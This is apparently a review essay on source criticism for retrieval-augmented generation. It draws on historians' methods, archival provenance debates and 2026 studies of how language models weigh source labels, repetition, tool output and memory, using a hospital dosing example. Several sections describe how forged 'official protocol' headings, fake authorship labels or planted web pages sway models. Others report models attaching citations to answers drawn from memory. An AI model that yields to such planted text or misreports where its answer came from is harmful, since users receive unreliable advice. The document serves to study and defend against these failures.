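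Software weakens the method in two other ways. A language model that rewrites every sentence and corrects the section number may leave no shared error to find, whereas Langlois and Seignobos could assume that a plagiarist nearly always gives himself away. One OCR program may also misread the same smudged typeface identically in two unrelated documents, which breaks their assumption that separate copyists make different mistakes. The two readings still don't confirm each other, but a family tree that traces their shared error to a common parent document would be wrong. For documents created inside the hospital, a record of what each writer or program used would be much better evidence than any comparison of texts.

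A copy can still be evidence of what its source has lost. Historians reconstruct missing chronicles from later writers who borrowed from them. If the newsletter mentions that the committee's chair signed the protocol on 20 February, that is some evidence of what the missing signature page contained, although it adds no support for 40 mg.

### What the author meant and could know

Internal criticism begins with the meaning of the text. Langlois and Seignobos insist that a historian read a whole document before using a phrase from it, because words vary in meaning with the period, region, author and surrounding passage. "Adult" might mean 16 and over in one hospital protocol and 18 and over in another. A model that receives only the dosing passage can't follow this rule, so a designer who wants to apply it would have the system also retrieve the definitions, or the whole protocol if it fits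 in the prompt.

The manual also describes how people who read with an answer already in mind take phrases that match it out of context and unconsciously build "an imaginary text" to replace the real one. Retrieval carries a similar risk. If the pharmacist asks whether the limit is 40 mg, the search may favour passages that mention 40 mg over a notice that lowers the limit without repeating the old figure.

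Historians next ask whether the author was honest and well informed. Langlois and Seignobos would ask this about each statement separately, because a document can be right about a date and wrong about a number. They list motives for lying, such as gain, vanity and the wish to please, as well as ordinary causes of error. Some reporters use the printed programme to describe meetings they never attended. Official minutes often misstate who was present because the rules demand full attendance. A signature on such minutes shows that the person agreed to them but doesn't prove that the person attended.

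These questions distinguish the pharmacist's sources quite well. The drug committee was in a position to know what limit it set. The newsletter's editor knew only what came from the committee or its papers, and may have had little interest in the details. The summarising program had no information about the dose beyond the text it received and whatever it had learned in training.

Historians and courts disagree about when to doubt a document. Langlois and Seignobos object to sorting authors into good and bad witnesses, as they say judges do, and then accepting whatever the good ones say. They say the historian should start by doubting every statement, without waiting for two documents to disagree. But even they don't recommend rejecting everything doubtful, and they ridicule Père Hardouin, a scholar who attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks. Under draft Rule 901(c),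 by contrast, a challenge has no effect without evidence behind it. A retrieval system can follow the historians when it checks passages and the courts when it decides which doubts to mention.

### Five conditions for a historian's retrieval system

Puren, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Aligner méthode historique et RAG*, have tried to turn these habits into requirements for software. They write that historians' acceptance of RAG is fragile. One visible error can discredit a whole system, because users have no shared way to tell an isolated mistake from a matter open to several readings or a question the system can't answer. Their proposal draws on experiments with French newspapers and parliamentary debates from 1870 to 1940, long and badly scanned collections in which context matters a great deal. It sets five conditions:

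1. **Anchor each source.** The system gives every document a stable identifier, date, edition and version, and discloses what OCR, cleaning and cutting did to the text. It also documents gaps in the collection.
2. **Separate quotation, paraphrase and inference.** A reader can see which part of the answer rests on which passage, and the answer really does depend on those passages.
3. **Restore the context.** The reader can open the text before and after a passage, or the whole document if necessary. The system also presents several sources, including ones that contradict each other.
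4. **Record how the answer came about.** The prompt, settings, model version and index are kept so that someone can rerun the analysis, change the number or length of passages, and tell whether an error came from the search or from the writing.
5. **Abstain when the evidence is too weak.** The system declines to produce a plausible synthesis that the passages don't support.

The fourth condition is harder to meet than it may look. Sulpovar and colleagues found that searches were unstable, so a faithful rerun may need the saved search results as well as the settings.

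Puren and colleagues also propose a label for each statement. "Attested" (*attesté*) means that cited passages support it. "Inferred" (*inféré*) means that the system deduced it from clues and can explain how. "Undecidable" (*indécidable*) means that the retrieved documents, their context or the quality of their text don't allow a decision, so the reader must go back to the documents.

This position paper tests no system. Nobody has yet shown that the five conditions reduce errors or that historians would apply the labels consistently. An example in the paper suggests that the labels will be difficult to assign. A RAG system answered a question about an 1887 bill that would make trainee priests do military service. It said that a deputy, Monsieur Freppel, suggests that the law aims to stop the recruitment of clergy and dechristianise France. The answer matches the reference answer word for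 word, and the paper marks it as correct.

In the printed extract, however, Freppel tells his opponents only that they would be acting as sectarians if they were deliberately trying to do these things. That may well be a veiled accusation, but reading it that way takes an inference. The answer also reports what "the press" thought of the Right's opposition, but its printed source is a single newspaper hostile to the Right. One historian might label the whole answer "attested" because it has citations, while another would label the first half "inferred" and attribute the second to that one newspaper.

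The labels also miss some doubts about a source, such as whether it is genuine. If a forged protocol says "40 mg", the claim that the limit is 40 mg would still count as attested. The pharmacist needs at least two labelled statements. The statement "The scan gives 40 mg" is attested. The statement "The scan is the protocol in force" might be inferred from the scan's place in the committee's folder, or undecidable if the store contains only the loose file.

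### Archives that answer questions

Several archives already offer RAG assistants to the public. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, Finn and Khosrowi discuss those of the European Parliament and the National Library of Luxembourg, along with a pilot at the US National Archives. They welcome the assistants as search tools, since a question in ordinary language can find related documents that share no keywords. But they object to presenting the output as history. The European Parliament invites people on its website "to chat directly with the Archive's documents", which hides the many people who chose what to write down, keep, catalogue and digitise.

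The assistants may also give a false impression of completeness. According to 2024 figures cited by Finn and Khosrowi, the Parliament's assistant based each answer on at most 10 documents and could search only 75,000 quality-checked files, or 5% of the 1.5 million available. A reader who sees a fluent answer with references has no reason to guess that most of the files were left out. Finn and Khosrowi suggest stating such limits prominently and calling the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer.

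They anticipate the reply that people misunderstood archives long before chatbots existed, and respond that the assistants make this worse because they are more opaque and error-prone than human experts. The article doesn't measure that difference, which may have shrunk as models improved. Its evidence about users is also thin. It consists largely of press coverage and online comments, including one from a LinkedIn user delighted that history is now available in a way that is "not filtered". The objection about coverage doesn't depend on any of this, since even a perfect model can't report the contents of a file it never searched.

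The Parliament's assistant does have a disclaimer that users can open, and Luxembourg's assistant warns that it may give inaccurate information. Finn and Khosrowi acknowledge that the answers sometimes point out possible bias in the documents. In their guidelines, Colavizza and Jaillant go further and ask archives to document what is missing from a digital collection and why, in a form that AI tools can also use.

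*The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account from an institution that runs such a system. Microsoft and the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library built the system on about 300,000 records from more than forty repositories. It keeps each record's source identifier and stores the original catalogue data unchanged and separate from AI-generated content. Curators can compare transcriptions with the page images, correct them, mark records as reviewed, and withdraw individual records from the index. These measures meet much of Puren and colleagues' first condition.

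In Wang and colleagues' system, records become searchable before any curator has reviewed them. Their description of its answers as grounded in a "verified corpus" is too generous while unreviewed transcriptions remain in the index, especially since handwriting is still the main source of errors. They report lessons from running the system but no controlled benchmark.

The library also runs an exhibit in which a life-size digital Roosevelt answers visitors in the first person, which goes well beyond the chat windows that Finn and Khosrowi criticise. Its builders argue that a search box helps only people who already know what to ask, and that someone who would never search an archive may still question a person standing in front of them. That is a reasonable argument for using the exhibit to attract interest. It doesn't address the objection about sources, because a visitor listening to Roosevelt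 is even less likely than a chat user to ask who transcribed the letter.

### Disputes about provenance

Archivists disagree about some of the ideas a designer might borrow, including provenance. The traditional principle of provenance assigns a body of records to one creator. The archival scholar Tom Nesmith has argued for a wider "societal provenance", using the example of a fur trader's birchbark journal from 1802–1803. The trader wrote it, but its material came from an Aboriginal practice of writing on bark, and the family that kept it and the editors who later published it also shaped what readers now have. On this view, a single "author" field leaves out much of a document's provenance.

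Others doubt that an archive can be a neutral store of evidence. Officials destroyed some of the records of apartheid South Africa, and archivists selected from the rest. Verne Harris described what survives as "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". Postmodern critics add that ideas of reliability and authenticity have changed over time, and that other societies may judge records differently. For the pharmacist, the absence of a conflicting document from the store is weak evidence that none exists, unless somebody has recorded what the store is supposed to contain.

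The basic terms have shifted. In 1989 Duranti called a document "genuine" if it is what it claims to be, and "authentic" if it has the elements designed to give it authenticity, so a document could be one without the other. By 1995 Duranti was using "authentic" for a record that is what it claims to be, and treating "genuine" as close to "truthful". A system that calls a source "authentic" should therefore tell its users what it checked.

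Machine learning has given provenance another meaning, usually the lineage of a dataset: where the material came from, how people processed it, and what licence applies. Frances Corry's 2026 article compares archives and machine learning. According to a university notice about it, *New Open-Access Article* (Pejathaya, 2026), Corry shows that archival ideas already influence how AI researchers document their datasets, as in the proposal "Datasheets for Datasets". Corry then asks whether archives could learn from AI developers' transparency practices and tell users the story behind a collection as well as what it contains.

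The two meanings of provenance can lead to different conclusions about the same file. An engineer who has logged the scan's upload, its OCR run and every passage extracted from it could fairly say that its provenance is complete. An archivist would still want to know which folder the clerk took the document from, and whether that folder also held the minutes approving it.

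## How language models respond to information about a source

A hospital could record where each file came from and put that information in the prompt beside each passage. This helps the pharmacist only if the model then gives the passages different weight. In experiments, models respond to information about a source even when it is false, and a second copy of a passage sometimes influences them more than that information does.

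### What a label changes

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the named source of a claim affects which of two contradictory claims a language model chooses. They used fictional people, buildings and organisations, so that no model could have learned the facts in training, and made 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Each of 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had to choose between the two details. They measured how the probability of each choice changed when they attributed each table to an invented source, such as a government registry or a social media user.

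All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. When both tables had sources, the overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. That ranking is a sensible default, though no ranking suits every question. Schuster and colleagues note that Americans in a 1951 study trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

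Repetition overturned the ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice and a government agency's table appeared once, all 13 models switched to the social media version, and probabilities shifted toward it by an average of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the two copies were attributed to different users, but only 6 points when a single copy was attributed to both users, and in that case the models stayed with the government version. Repeating the text therefore had a much larger effect than adding a second source. In the pharmacist's case, three documents that give 40 mg could outweigh one official notice that gives 20 mg, even if the system labels all four correctly.

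Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training of one small model removed up to 79% of the repetition effect, though only on this artificial task.

Asking a model about its preferences is a poor way to discover them. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models picked the opposite source from the one they had favored when choosing between tables.

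In the main test, models had to choose between two letters without reasoning or giving a free-form answer, so the test can't show how a model would describe a conflict to a pharmacist. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, even though nothing in the unlabelled tables could settle the question.

Labels also affect which documents a model cites. In a Leiden University thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 500 questions from each of two standard collections. Each model received ten retrieved documents per question, only one of which contained the answer. Abolghasemi labelled each document in the prompt as written by a human or a language model, then swapped the labels without changing the documents.

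All three models cited the right document more often when it carried the "human" label and the others carried the "LLM" label. In one test, humans had written all ten documents, so every "LLM" label was false. Llama 3 cited the right document for 78% of questions when the labels favoured it and 70% when they did not. The figures for GPT-4 were 74% and 71%. The answers changed less. Llama 3's share of correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points when the labels favoured the right document, and GPT-4's fell by 1 point. False labels may therefore have more effect on which document readers check than on the answer they receive.

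These are old models, and the prompt drew attention to authorship, which may have exaggerated the effect. Each question also had only one useful document, so the results can't show how a model chooses between two good sources. A preference for human authors is not always a fault. The pharmacist would want the system to cite the newsletter instead of the AI-written summary of it. But anyone can exploit the same preference by typing "written by a pharmacist" at the top of a generated page.

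### How evidence moves an answer

A model usually has some answer in parametric memory before it reads a passage. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for how the two combine. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to each possible answer y before it sees any evidence. After a message e proposes one particular answer, the probabilities become

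p(y | e) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) × exp(φ(y))

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. Kawada and Kellis call φ(y) the tilt. It is the boost that the message gives to the answer it proposes, and it is zero for every other answer. The exponent 1+a is the *prior weight*, which sets how much of the model's initial preference remains.

A model that followed Bayes' rule would have a = 0 and so a prior weight of one, because the rule only multiplies the initial probabilities by the strength of the evidence. A weight below one weakens the initial preferences. Suppose a model initially favours 20 mg over 40 mg by 8 to 1, then reads a passage that is four times as probable if 40 mg is right as if 20 mg is right (a likelihood ratio of 4). A Bayesian model would still favour 20 mg, by 2 to 1. A model with a prior weight of one third would first shrink the 8 to its cube root, 2, and the passage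 would then lead it to favour 40 mg by 2 to 1.

Under Bayes' rule, how much a source's report should raise confidence in a claim depends on which errors the source makes as well as how many. Suppose an OCR program reads 90% of doses correctly. If half of its misreadings of "10" come out as "40", a reading of "40" is 18 times more probable when the page has "40" than when it has "10" (0.9 divided by 0.05). If only 1% of those misreadings come out as "40", the ratio is 900. A single trust score for the program would not capture this difference.

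Kawada and Kellis measured the prior weight with arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. They recorded the probability that a model gave to the right answer and to several wrong ones, then showed it a message reporting a wrong value, such as 137. The prior weight is the share of the initial gap between right and wrong answers that remained after the message. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested this way, so each discounted its initial answer more than it should under Bayes' rule. The full study covered twelve open-weight models from four families and eight domains, including logic, physics and genetics, in more than ten million trials.

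When a user reported a calculator's result, the typical boost multiplied the odds of the reported value by more than a thousand in every model. That may be reasonable for a working calculator, but it is probably too much for a stranger's report of what one showed. The formula is approximate because some of the boost spread to other answers.

Initial answers still mattered, because models accepted a wrong value more readily when they already leaned towards it. Gemma 4 31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time, against 6% for comparable wrong values. This suggests a particular danger for retrieval, because a false dose that many websites have copied may be in both the model's training data and the document store, and the model would then be least likely to reject it.

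How much a source helps also depends on how well the model would do without it. A slightly wrong value raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems that models almost never solved alone, but cut it from 76% to 22% on problems that they usually solved. No fixed rule about when to trust a source can be best for both kinds of problem.

The formula reweights the previous result with each new message, so a prior weight of one third falls to one ninth after two messages. Tests with two messages roughly matched this. Later messages counted for more, and a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. The order of independent messages would make no difference to a Bayesian model, but an agentic system that searches many times might answer differently depending on which document it fetches last.

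Most of the models largely ignored an exact repeat of a message. This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding, especially since both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The results may differ because a model can work out a sum itself but had only the tables as evidence for the fictional facts.

### The same value from a different speaker

Kawada and Kellis also varied the apparent source of the wrong value. In arithmetic trials, it appeared either in the user's message or as the output of a software tool. All nine models adopted the wrong value more often when it came from the tool. They also kept less of their initial preference, with prior weights of 0.00 to 0.44 for the tool and 0.30 to 0.85 for the user. The tool's name made little difference.

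The user's wording made more difference. "My calculator showed 137" persuaded all nine models more often than "I believe the answer is 137", with a median gap of about 18 percentage points. When the user added that they might have mistyped the sum, the persuasion rates for eight of the nine models fell between those for the other two wordings. On one DNA task, however, Llama 3.3 70B adopted wrong answers from a tool less often than from a user.

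The researchers wrote these wrong values themselves, without a calculator, so the models were responding to a description of a source. In many RAG systems, retrieved passages reach the model as the output of a search tool. A model could therefore give a planted web page the extra weight it gives to tool output, even though the tool only fetched the page.

### Why a label cannot prove its own origin

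A better model would not fix this. Kawada and Kellis prove a limit on what any reader can infer from text alone, and for this they separate three meanings of provenance:

- *Claimed provenance* is what a text says about its own origin, such as a heading that reads "official protocol".
- *Role-based provenance* is the text's position in the conversation, such as the user's message or a tool's output.
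- *Authenticated provenance* is an origin that someone has established by means outside the text.

If both the hospital and a forger could have written a text, a rule that judges its source from the text alone has to give the same verdict in either case, so the rule can't reliably be right. If the rule gives extra weight to texts that look like the hospital's, the forger's text gets the same extra weight as the hospital's would.

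The error rate depends on how well the forger imitates the hospital. Let Q₁ be the probability distribution of the hospital's texts and Q₀ that of the forger's. The *total variation distance* between them, TV(Q₁, Q₀), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the two origins are equally likely to begin with, the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve is

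½ × (1 − TV(Q₁, Q₀))

If a forger often gets the template wrong, the distance might be 0.6, and the best rule would be wrong 20% of the time. If the forger imitates perfectly, the distance is 0 and the best rule is wrong half the time, no better than a coin toss. The distance also limits how much more weight a rule can give, on average, to genuine texts than to forged ones, so that difference is zero when the imitation is perfect.

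The words "official protocol" inside a passage don't prove who wrote it, because anyone who can write the passage can include those words. If a forger would include them as reliably as the hospital does, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of forgery don't change. Comparing the document with others from the same office, as archivists do, can still catch a careless forger, but not one who imitates those documents perfectly.

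A source label outside the passage is no more reliable than one inside it if the software copied the label from the title page or file name. The label is evidence of the source when it comes from a record that the passage's writer could not change, such as an upload log that names the account used. Role-based provenance, which relies on the text's position in the model's input, is also unreliable if other people can put text in a trusted position. Even if they can't, the position shows only that the search tool returned the passage.

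A rule can identify an origin reliably only if it uses something a forger can't imitate. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a code that is made with a secret key and that software checks outside the prompt. If the key is κ bits long and the forger doesn't have it, the error rate is at most 2^−(κ+1), which is negligible for keys of ordinary length.

Even then, the code would not show that the text is true, as the hospital's genuine but mistaken newsletter illustrates. Alpay and Alpay (2026) prove this in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*. The same signed statement could be true in one possible world and an honest mistake in another, and a checker that sees only the statement must give the same verdict in both.

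### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Good information about a source is also useless if the model registers it but doesn't change its answer. Kawada and Kellis tested a related failure with logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, one condition at a time.

In one test, the twelve models judged 2,287 wrong solutions to puzzles. When they could show their working, eleven models rejected at least 90% of the solutions, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. In a separate test, the models had to solve the puzzles after a user or a tool had supplied the same wrong solutions. They adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. The figure was 100% for Qwen3 32B, which had rejected all of them.

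The two tests ran under different conditions, so this result is less damning than it sounds. The prompt for solving the puzzles demanded an answer with no working, and the researchers had switched off the models' thinking modes. When they asked for a quick verdict with no working, ten of the twelve models could not tell valid solutions from invalid ones. The models also did not see their earlier rejections when answering. The experiment shows that models may not use a check they can perform, but it is weaker evidence that they would override a verdict they had just written down.

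Results from other tasks suggest that written reasoning can help when models use it. In physics and biology problems, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before they answered, but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma 4 31B, which wrote more when allowed to, adopted 93% of wrong answers with no written reasoning, 45% when its reasoning was shortest, and 21% when it was longest. When it rejected a proposal in a genetics task, it gave its own solution instead 80% of the time. A system that makes the model check each source in writing before it answers might therefore do better than the puzzle results imply, though nobody ran that test.

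A model's later comments on a source may also be misleading. Kawada and Kellis altered the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B so that it stopped adopting the wrong values it was shown in 60 arithmetic problems. Before answering, the model called the value correct in 58 of the 60 problems, with or without the alteration. After answering, it called the value incorrect in all 60 altered runs but only 31 of the unaltered ones, so its later verdict changed with its answer. The test covered one small model and 60 problems, but it gives auditors a reason not to accept a model's own account of why it trusted a document.

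Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, looked for a similar gap within a single conversation. They scripted six four-turn conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. The turns were a general question, a follow-up, a request to reconcile conflicting evidence, and a request for a recommendation. At every turn the system retrieved five documents and kept those from earlier turns in the prompt. Some documents were misleading, for example because they falsely claimed authority.

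Qwen2.5 7B acknowledged a contradiction in 51% of its replies to the third turn, the highest rate of the four main models, but 67% of its final recommendations counted as dangerous. Mistral 7B acknowledged a contradiction in only 12% of its replies, and 18% of its final recommendations counted as dangerous. Within each of the four models, acknowledging a contradiction made little difference to whether the recommendation was dangerous.

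Allowing models to express uncertainty sharply increased acknowledgements but had mixed effects on their advice. Qwen2.5 7B's rate of dangerous recommendations fell from 67% to 35%, while Llama 3 8B's rose from 39% to 47%. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family made dangerous recommendations more often, with the rate rising from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94% at 32 billion.

These percentages are much too high to take literally. The grader was another language model, which agreed poorly with human graders and overstated danger by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. The researchers also detected acknowledgements by searching for keywords, and the word "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the matches. Human grading of a smaller sample supported the basic finding that models can acknowledge a conflict and still give unsafe advice. Six scripted conversations with older models can't show how often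 this happens in current products.

The pharmacist could see the same failure in an answer that contains a caveat that the sources disagree but still recommends 40 mg. An evaluation that gave credit for the caveat would pass this answer.

### Labelling a record or leaving it out

Because models respond to labels unevenly, a designer might prefer to keep doubtful material out of the prompt. Alpay and Alpay compared labelling with removal in a small pilot. They invented 32 cases about groups such as a choir and a reading circle, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone had authorised a registration. They then added zero, one or five copies of a summary that contradicted the original record. The model received the records without source labels, with source labels, or after software called a *gate* had removed every summary.

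They asked each question twice, once with the answer options in each order, which made 576 paired conditions. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 64.

| What the model received | No summary | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records without source labels | 37 | 36 | 28 |
| Records with source labels | 45 | 34 | 32 |
| Labelled records after the gate | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Labels helped as long as nothing contradicted the original record. With five contradictory summaries, accuracy fell to 32 out of 64, no better than guessing, even though the labels identified the summaries as an assistant's work and the instructions gave priority to original records. The gate was perfectly stable by design, because it removed the summaries and the model then received the same prompt each time. The bottom row therefore does not measure the model's own resistance to bad summaries.

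The pilot used only one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is tiny by current standards. The model was also unreliable, changing its answer in 19 of the 32 cases with labels and no summaries when the options swapped places. Every label was correct, so the pilot did not test what happens when someone falsifies one. The results can't show how a larger model would treat labels, or how well a gate would work on a real document store.

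If the hospital used a gate that removed the AI-written summary, the pharmacist would lose nothing as long as the newsletter was still in the store. If the newsletter had been lost, the gate would hide the only remaining trace of its contents. The gate would also let through a forgery filed as a protocol, because it relies on the label the forger supplied.

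## Whether the cited document produced the claim

A model may not use the documents in its prompt, even when they are all sound. Suppose the pharmacist's system retrieves only the signed, current protocol, answers "40 mg" and cites it. The model may have taken the figure from the protocol, or it may have generated the figure from its training and added the citation afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation.

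If the drug committee lowers the limit from 40 mg to 20 mg, a model that reads the protocol will report the new figure, but a model that relies on memory may still answer 40 mg and cite the new protocol for it. Researchers therefore alter what the model receives and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. After the model answered a question, they added a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. Those words alone don't support the statement, so citing the altered passage suggests that the model was matching words. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already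 cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B and asked how often the model would cite the same passage with nothing planted in it. This baseline rate is 100% for passages that the first answer already cites for another sentence. Planting lowered the rate for these passages to between 79% and 90%, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation without the baseline. This is a reason to be wary of the 55% figure, although Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the original statement reappeared.

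In the cleaner version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan added words from the model's answer to a passage it had not cited, and counted only citations attached to the matching sentence. Citations moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on questions about other web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When four words of that answer were added to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

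They acknowledge that citing the plot summary could count as obedience, since the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and, after planting, the summary did contain the words. A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read Ledger's name in the right article and then attached the wrong marker. Planting shows how a model chooses its citations but not where it got the answer.

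Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to make citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on the final answer. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, but the agents were given five passages and could not search as they had been trained to.

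### Changing a value and asking again

Abbas and colleagues test the origin of the answer itself with a method they call *counterfactual value substitution*:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages.
2. Software finds a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. The software replaces it with a false number throughout the passages, including their titles.
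4. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
5. If the new answer gives the false number, the claim counts as coming from the passages. If it gives the original number, which is no longer in the prompt, the claim counts as coming from memory. If it gives neither, the researchers discard the case.

When given passages edited to date the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5 7B answered 1967. The answer is wrong, but it shows that the model took the date from the passages. When the founding date of the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, the same model answered 1037 and cited two passages that no longer contained that year.

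The experiment tested six open-weight models on 800 questions each, with five passages per question. The table shows the share of classifiable claims that came from memory, grouped by how far the dates were moved.

| Model | 2–5 years | 18–40 years (default) | 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | not tested | 1.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | not tested | 6.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 3B | not tested | 8.3% | not tested |
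| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | 15.7% | not tested |

The rate rose with size within the Qwen family, though the differences among the three largest models are uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice its size, so model family matters too. The four models above 1.5B attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages.

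An earlier version of the experiment produced much higher rates because the software had changed the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text, and a model that took the right year from the title was counted as answering from memory. The researchers caught this when human checkers disagreed with the software on 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. Fixing it, and dropping cases where the question contained the answer, cut the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2% and for Llama from 22.3% to 15.7%. An auditor who tried this on the hospital's protocol would also have to change 40 in every heading, table and footnote.

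Three people then judged 120 cases from Qwen2.5 14B without seeing the software's labels, and their majority verdict matched the software's label in 83% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the people chose "memory" where the software's label was "passages", mostly because the model's answer followed the passage but included an objection to it.

### What the substitution measures

As the table shows, models rejected a false date more often when it was further from the true one. Rejecting a date that is two centuries off is reasonable, and a model that does so may well have read the passage. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they regard the smallest change as the closest to a test of whether the document produced the claim. For the pharmacist's protocol, an auditor should therefore try 30 mg rather than 4,000 mg.

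Even a small change to the passages creates a conflict that the original run did not have. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet for 191 of these it followed the edited passages, so the test counted them as coming from the passages. In the original run, the model's memory and the passages agreed, and either might have been enough. The test shows which one the model follows when they disagree. That is probably the more useful thing to know for a hospital that revises its protocols, but it doesn't establish where the original 40 mg came from.

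The largest Qwen model flagged the planted value as doubtful in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, while the 7B model did so once. The researchers had not planned for this behavior. For example, when asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the largest model gave the planted year, 2029, and warned that the source might contain an error. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. A reader would surely prefer such an answer to one that gave either number without comment.

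The method works only when the answer and the passages share a number. About 70% of answers in the main collection met this condition, but only 16.5% and 21.8% did in two others. Abbas and colleagues tested no models above 14 billion parameters, and the rise within one model family is a poor basis for predictions about frontier systems.

The closest evidence on larger models suggests the opposite. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had already given their own answer, the rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and all the models tested resisted the false sentence more often on well-known facts. But these models cited nothing and saw one sentence instead of several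 passages, and newer versions have replaced them. Someone could run the full substitution test on a current frontier system, since it only requires changing the passages and getting a second answer.

### Detecting memory without editing the documents

A live system would need a warning sign that works on ordinary documents. Abbas and colleagues compared ten candidates by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

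Citations are usually checked by *entailment*, in which a second model judges whether the passage implies the claim. This check scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, which is no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model working from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, so the check passes. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but in their experiment the remembered number had been removed from the passages the checker read. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 claims from memory matched a number in the passage it cited, yet the checker missed these plain contradictions and gave the claims a higher average score than the others (0.33 against 0.21). A better checker could do well in this experiment and still fail with the pharmacist, because the pharmacist's protocol does list 40 mg.

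The best signals came from comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. The passages change these probabilities little if the model can already produce the number without them. Two versions of this comparison averaged an AUROC of 0.79, but the number to examine had to be specified in advance. When the software had to scan every number in the answer, the score for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The signal is also better at detecting whether the model could have produced the number without the passages than whether it actually did. Among claims that the model could have made without the passages, the signal scored only 0.65.

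Methods that read a model's internal activity may do better. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes distinguished outputs based on the model's memory from those based on its context with an F1 score of up to 0.96. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so wording alone explains some of the result but not most of it.

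To get reliable labels, Brink and colleagues made sure that only one source could supply each answer. They either removed from the passage a name the model knew or left in a name it did not know. This avoids the artificial conflict of the substitution test but leaves out the pharmacist's case, in which memory and the protocol both supply 40 mg. Nobody has a dependable label for that case, so it is hard to say how well a probe would handle it.

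### When a flag is worth raising

A detector can rank claims better than chance and still not be worth using. Abbas and colleagues work out when a system should flag a claim as possibly coming from memory. Let *p* be the detector's precision, the share of flagged claims that really did come from memory. Let a false flag cost 1, and let a missed claim cost *c*. On average, each flag then saves *p* × *c* and wastes (1 − *p*) × 1. Flagging pays if

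*p* × *c* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to *p* > 1/(1 + *c*)

If both errors are equally bad, *c* is 1 and more than half of the flags must be right. No model reached that level. The best precision was 0.45, on Qwen2.5 14B, so 55 of every 100 flags were false.

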